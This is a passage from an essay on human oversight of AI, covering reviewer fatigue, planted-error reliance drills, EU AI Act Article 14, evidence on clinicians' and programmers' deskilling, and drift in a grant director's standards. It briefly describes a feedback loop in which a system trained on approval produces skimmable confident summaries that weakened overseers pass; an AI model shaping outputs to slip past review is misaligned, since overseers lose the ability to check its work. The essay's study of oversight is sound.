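These figures come from very few people. The 47.8% is 11 out of 23 people, but no whole number out of 23 gives 93.8%. That figure is probably 15 out of 16, so the two percentages describe different groups. Even so, if only 11 people had the right answer, at least four of the 15 confident people were wrong. The study had no control group, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

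Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could verify answers but did not test this ability. The share who said they could check solutions to difficult problems in general fell from 85.7% in the first wave to 68.1% in the third. People can apparently doubt their ability to check AI answers in general and still feel sure about a specific one. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that people who used AI on logical reasoning tests scored higher than people who worked alone but overestimated how well they had done.

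The kind of help people get from an AI system may affect how well they check it. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. Spatola explains in a later article that people relied more over time on formats that gave direct answers. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system began giving wrong guidance.

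A short trial could therefore mislead the foundation. The director might approve good lists faster every month, and the foundation would find out how much she had stopped noticing only when the system produced a bad list. She could ask the system for the relevant evidence from each application before asking for its recommendation, though Spatola's results don't show how much this would help with grants.

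### The legal duty to oversee effectively

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it, according to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act. The Act also includes a warning, quoted by Hunter and colleagues, about people "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". Organisations that use high-risk systems must also ensure that their overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

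The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amendment postponed it a few days before its planned start on 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists some uses that control access to essential services as high-risk. The duty would probably cover a council's system for deciding which families get benefits, but probably not a private foundation's choice of charities.

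Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. People often can't do what the rules ask of them, and their presence then makes a flawed system look legitimate. An agency can defend the system by pointing to the official who signs every decision, and blame the official when it fails. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

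AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* complains that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for oversight without examining how AI affects the overseer's decisions. This seems a little unfair, since the Act does mention over-reliance, but mentioning it doesn't show anyone how to prevent it.

A defender of Article 14 could reply to Green that the Act requires effective oversight, not just an overseer. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, its provider hasn't met the requirement, and a regulator has grounds to act. This reply works only if regulators ask for evidence that the oversight is effective, rather than accepting a job title and a training certificate.

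An imperfect overseer may also be better than none. A parent who is wrongly refused a benefit may have unusual circumstances that the system's designers never considered, and an official with the power to override the system can listen. Mitchell and colleagues blame much of the failure on how developers and employers set up the work. They recommend pauses at important points, interfaces that help people follow what the system is doing, rotation of overseers and training to recognise fatigue.

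These replies are good reasons for using oversight as an additional safeguard. They are much weaker reasons for an agency to adopt a system that it would reject if no person were checking it. If that person catches errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the agency should make its decision assuming that about 86% of the system's errors will get through.

### How to tell whether approval means anything

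An approval rate can't show whether a reviewer is checking properly. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are bad. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 30 outputs at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the 30 bad ones.

A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in an August 2026 article that they accepted 97%. The system may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

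Review times can reveal the worst cases. A trustee who approves a 15-page application 40 seconds after opening it hasn't read it. But keeping the application open for half an hour doesn't prove that a trustee read it carefully.

A better test is to plant errors, as the director did with her AI critic. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their staff. The director can't run the test on herself because she would know where the errors were, but a colleague could take 100 sound recommendations from past years and put an error into 30 of them.

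If she catches 12 of the 30 errors, her estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 58%. If she caught 120 of 300, the interval would narrow to about 35% to 46%.

The 70 sound recommendations matter because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. If the director also rejects 28 of those 70, she is rejecting good and bad recommendations at the same 40% rate, so she isn't telling them apart, even though her detection rate looks respectable.

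She may do better in this test than in real work, because errors are more common in the test and she may guess that it is one. Planting one error in each real list would be more realistic, but a foundation that makes one list a year would need 30 years to plant 30 errors. Several foundations could pool their results instead. Anthropic did something similar by planting one command per tester, which gave a good estimate for the group but very little information about any individual.

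Tests during real work also carry risks. Someone has to remove the error before the foundation pays out any money. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly choose the timing to avoid emergencies, and they would never run a live test in nuclear command. They also recommend talking to staff afterwards. People who fear being tricked may become anxious, reject good advice, or turn to other AI tools that nobody monitors.

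Missing a planted error doesn't necessarily mean that the director relied too much on the system. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that to measure this, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. If the director notices a trial's flaw when reading alone but misses it after seeing the system's recommendation, changing how she checks could help. If she misses it both times, she needs to learn some statistics or ask a statistician.

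As with the critic, planted errors can test value judgments only when people already agree on the answer. For example, the colleague could alter a recommendation to contradict the trustees' definition of early help.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reducing the number of requests is promising because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. But the study didn't randomly assign some people fewer prompts, so it doesn't show how much this would help. Requests that people no longer see also still have to be handled somehow. The director could let the system apply simple eligibility rules by itself, with occasional checks, and focus on the applications the rules don't settle.

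Judging before seeing the AI's answer prevents anchoring on it. It also takes the most work, and a director who first judged all 200 applications would have no reason to delegate. She could instead judge ten chosen at random, which would take five hours, and then compare her scores with the system's. The comparison would also give her the record she needs to measure over-reliance. The evidence on anchoring supports this check, but the check can't help with errors she wouldn't recognise.

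Requiring people to give reasons seems less reliable. A tired reviewer can write "strong application, good value" without reading anything, or copy the system's paragraph. Reminding people of their responsibility may not help either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which telling people they were responsible for the final decision made no difference, but telling them about the system's error rates and biases led them to choose suitable candidates more often. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with a medical setting in which warnings also reduced how much people took on an AI's biases.

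A required reason would probably be more useful if the reviewer had to look something up to give it. The director could ask each trustee for the page of the application that contains the best argument against funding it. The system can make this easier by citing pages in its explanations. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people overrelied on AI less often when its explanations were simpler than the task, and when correct answers earned a bigger reward.

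Incentives also raised the share of faulty AI advice that people rejected, from 20% to 42%, in logic puzzle experiments described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People still accepted more than half of the faulty advice. The foundation could give the director credit for the errors she finds and extra time when she rejects a grant. It should also count how many good grants she rejects, or she may start reporting errors that aren't there.

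A second reviewer, like a second AI critic, helps most if they catch errors the first one misses. Two people who each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%, and five would catch just over half. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same things and may relax if they know someone else is checking. Anthropic's testers and the automated check together caught 89.6%, nearly all because of the check. The director may therefore gain more from a good automated check than from another tired colleague when the errors are factual, but for value judgments she would probably do better to ask someone with different experience.

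## Keeping the skill and standards that checking requires

Planted errors can show how well the director catches mistakes this year, but not whether she will still catch them after ten years of working from the system's lists, or whether a successor who has never chosen grants without the system will catch any. There are three ways delegation could gradually take away the ability to check.

The director's skill could fade. Reading every application may have taught her that "families reached" sometimes means leaflets posted, or that a charity whose staff costs double in a year is often in trouble. If she reads only the 20 on the list, she gets less practice at noticing such things, and a new director might never learn to notice them. The term "deskilling" covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it.

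Her own standard could move towards the system's. Suppose she would have scored a project for intensive family work at 80 out of 100 before she started using the system, and the system scores it at 40. She queries any score that differs from hers by more than 25 points. If her view of such projects moves a fifth of the way towards the system's each year, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32, then 26, then 20. By the fourth year she no longer queries the score, although the system has not improved.

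She could also lose track of what the system leaves out. Over five years it might read 1,000 applications and show her 100. If a few groups that support grandparents raising their grandchildren apply every year and never make the list, she may not know they exist. Her idea of a strong application will come entirely from the ones the system selects.

Each problem can occur without the others. A skilled director with firm views still can't choose a charity she has never heard of. Reading every rejected application won't much help a director who has come to agree with all the rejections.

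### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its human operators get and the less they know about what is going on. She described this as an irony of automation because the operators are then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Suppose the system used to make ten bad choices in every 100 and the director caught six of them. A better version makes five, but she is out of practice and catches one. Four bad choices get through either way, so the foundation gains nothing from the improvement. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

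Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, summarising their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes steps faster than a person can review them, and the reviewer is often also trying to do their own work. Approval fatigue within a session may pass after a rest, but a lost skill takes longer to rebuild.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. A weakened overseer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so a system that learns from approval writes more of them. These summaries then give the overseer even less reason to think.

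One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons not to rely on the comparison, but they don't show how much skill people lose.

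### Skill loss among doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths in the bowel. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

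The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, so the AI may not have made up for the loss.

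AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates, however. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might be responsible. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be because those earlier rates were high by chance.

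A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it, and measured how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
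|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. But the less experienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall of roughly five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one.

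The director's position is closer to the Polish doctors', since she would keep using the system every year. Her skill may be harder to maintain than theirs, because nobody can report to her on her grants the way a laboratory can tell a doctor whether a growth was an adenoma.

### Skills that never form

Someone new to a job has more to lose by handing work to AI, because doing that work is also their training. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

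The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and weren't significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did | People | Average quiz score |
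|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

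These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions may already have been better learners. The last row is still a warning for a director who relies on an AI critic. The critic might catch errors that she would miss, but she won't necessarily get better at finding them. The experiment also took about an hour, and it shows that people learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

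Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after about 15 minutes of AI help. In their second experiment, 585 people worked on fractions, about half of them with help from GPT-5, which the researchers then took away without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

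The first experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. That probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI, because AI could help the others pass. Nobody was paid for correct answers in either experiment, so some people may have stopped trying rather than become less able. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports a similar pattern in a logic-puzzle experiment (2026), where people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone.

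In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that AI harms skill when it replaces practice and may speed up learning when it supplements practice. Two programmers can therefore produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in what they can do without it. Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as getting more problems right at the first attempt, so the study provides weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would.

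AI can also change what people ask their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study of junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or choosing a library, but still asked them about project conventions, business rules and the design of the whole system. Most participants also thought they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. Dividing questions this way might still work well. As long as the director still knows why the trustees care about early help, a trainee at the foundation could ask the director about that and ask the AI what "restricted funds" means.

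These developers also said they skipped articles and documentation that they would once have read while looking for an answer. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they used AI. Both findings are consistent with the worry that people stop looking beyond what a system shows them, but neither shows that the developers or doctors missed a better option as a result.

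### Moral judgment as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people can lose their skill in moral judgment too. In her view, people learn to judge well by practising, much as they learn a craft. Someone who cares for a sick parent gets better at noticing what another person needs and at responding patiently when it is difficult. If a robot takes over the care, the parent may be comfortable, but the child loses the practice. Vallor also thinks technology could help people develop moral skills if they design and use it for that purpose.

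A director who chooses grants herself has to turn down good projects, explain why to the people who run them, and sometimes find out later what happened to the families. If she mostly approves a list, she does less of this. But she still makes moral decisions about her staff, friends and family, and some of that practice may carry over.

Practice doesn't guarantee improvement either. A director can have 20 years of practice and still undervalue large benefits to a few families. Vallor's argument is strongest where people notice the effects of their decisions and learn from them. It is also hard to test, because the credentials problem makes it hard to tell who has good moral judgment, and therefore who is losing it.

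Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found that between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases for value judgments, meaning that the user systematically left moral questions to the AI, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

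Milder cases were more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A few users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. This is mildly reassuring, but such a change is hard to detect in a single conversation. Someone who regrets a message might come back and say so, but someone whose standard has moved towards the AI's answers has no reason to complain, because the answers now seem right. Ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion.

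### Do people's standards drift?

Experiments on political persuasion suggest how long an AI's influence lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect had gone after five to ten months. If a director uses the system once a year, much of its influence on her might therefore fade between rounds. If the foundation makes grants every week, the system could persuade her again before the last effect has gone.

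The researchers told the AI in these experiments to persuade people. A system that only recommends grants isn't meant to change the director's values, so it may move them less. But people hear about politics from many sources, while the system may be her main source of information about the applicants. It also gives her explicit recommendations with reasons, and she has to act on them.

The system could also weaken her confidence without changing her mind. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The AI made people less confident in their beliefs, sometimes for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it made them more confident. A director who still prefers the intensive family work but no longer trusts her preference might approve the debt advice anyway.

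None of these experiments followed professionals whose job is to apply a standard, and even ten months is short compared with a career. They show that an AI can shift people's views for a time, but not whether small shifts add up over years of choosing which grants to fund.

Some change would also be welcome. If the system's output shows the director that parents who work on weekdays can't get to a debt clinic, and she gives more weight to opening hours from then on, she has learned something. A change is learning rather than drift if she can give a reason for it that would have persuaded her before she got used to the system's lists. "We always fund this sort of thing now" would not have persuaded her.

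### Where the calculator analogy fails

People have lost many skills to machines without much harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have GPS. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values.

Calculators are an even more hopeful example, because the collapse in mathematical ability that teachers feared never came. Osano thinks students kept their ability because they learned the basics first and because calculators could do only a narrow part of the work. A calculator can't decide which calculation a problem needs, so students still had to learn that. But generative AI can attempt every part of the work, and its mistakes can sound as convincing as its correct answers. Osano concludes that we can't tell from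 the history of calculators whether delegating to AI is safe.

Delegating the standard of correctness also leaves people without an independent way to check the system's judgment. If everyone at the foundation forgot how to multiply, they could still confirm that 17 times 24 is 408 by adding up twenty-four 17s or using a different calculator. A driver who can't navigate by the stars still finds out when GPS has led them to the wrong town. But if the director, her staff and her trustees have all learned from the system what a good grant is, they will agree with its choices, and their agreement won't be evidence that the choices are good.

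The analogy therefore holds well when the director delegates execution, such as ranking charities by cost per child. It holds partly for interpretation, because the foundation can keep a written record of what it meant by "early help". It is weakest for evaluation, because people checking the system may need a standard that didn't come from the system.

Nobody's standard is fully independent. The director learned hers from former bosses, colleagues and the habits of her profession. Some of those habits were probably bad, and a good system might correct some of the bad ones. But her colleagues disagreed with one another, so she could compare their views. If hundreds of foundations learn from the same system, they may lose much of that disagreement.

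### Ways to preserve competence

The simplest remedy is regular work without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If the director judges ten random applications each year to guard against anchoring, she gets this practice too. On average, the system will have rejected nine of the ten, so she also sees applications she would otherwise miss. To check whether her standards have drifted, she could rescore a few applications from five years ago without looking at her old scores. If most of her scores have moved towards the system's, she should ask what changed her mind.

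Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Doctors at the Polish clinics did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, but their detection rate without it still fell. If the AI caused that fall, alternating wasn't enough to prevent it. People may also need feedback on their unaided work, such as a colleague's view of the applications the director scored.

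A small foundation can also use rotation to make one person's drift easier to spot, by having a trustee take over the unaided review every third year. However, each person then gets less practice.

The foundation can protect against drift more directly by writing down its standards in advance. The trustees could record what they mean by early help, how they weigh small benefits to many families against large benefits to a few, and their verdicts on ten difficult cases. They could still change the standard, but they would have to do it openly and give a reason. If they let the system redraft the document each year, the document will drift along with them. A written standard also doesn't maintain the skill of applying it, and it can't list kinds of project that nobody has thought of.

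Another approach is to make people explain the work they put their names to. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, will try this for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that the organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the last two meetings.

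Under the new rules, submissions are public and must carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and how the proof overcomes the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

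The organisers call these policies experiments, and there are no results yet. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors will hear the decisions on 1 February 2027. An author could rehearse an AI-written explanation, and a recorded talk gives reviewers no chance to ask questions. A clear talk also doesn't show that the proof is correct, so the paper still has to contain the full proof.

The director's trustees could set a harder test in less time. At the meeting, they could pick three grants and ask her to explain each one without notes, then ask what would have changed her mind and which rejected applicant came closest. Preparing for this would make her work through the system's reasons and put them in her own words. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) describes this reworking as part of what turns AI-assisted work into lasting ability, along with choosing what to delegate, checking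 the output and later managing with less help.

Explaining the list won't be enough to protect her standard, because she could get good at giving the system's reasons and find them more convincing each time she repeats them. She should therefore explain how the grants measure up to the trustees' written standard, and people who haven't read the system's reasons should ask some of the questions.

| Method | What it mainly protects | Main weakness |
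|---|---|---|
| Judging random applications unaided | Skill and knowledge of what the system rejects | Practice without feedback may not be enough |
| Rotating reviewers | Skill across several people, and a second view of the standard | Each person gets less practice |
| Writing standards in advance | The standard | People can lose the skill of applying it |
| Explaining choices and answering questions | Understanding of the reasons | A good explanation can defend a bad choice |

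A new director has no old skill to maintain, so these methods may come too late for her. Osano's rule for students, "construct before you delegate", suggests she should choose some grants herself before seeing any of the system's lists. She could spend about 20 hours reading 40 applications from an earlier year, then choose four and discuss them with someone who knows how those projects turned out. Osano leaves open whether people need to do the work themselves before they can judge it, or whether this only seems necessary because of how they have always learned.
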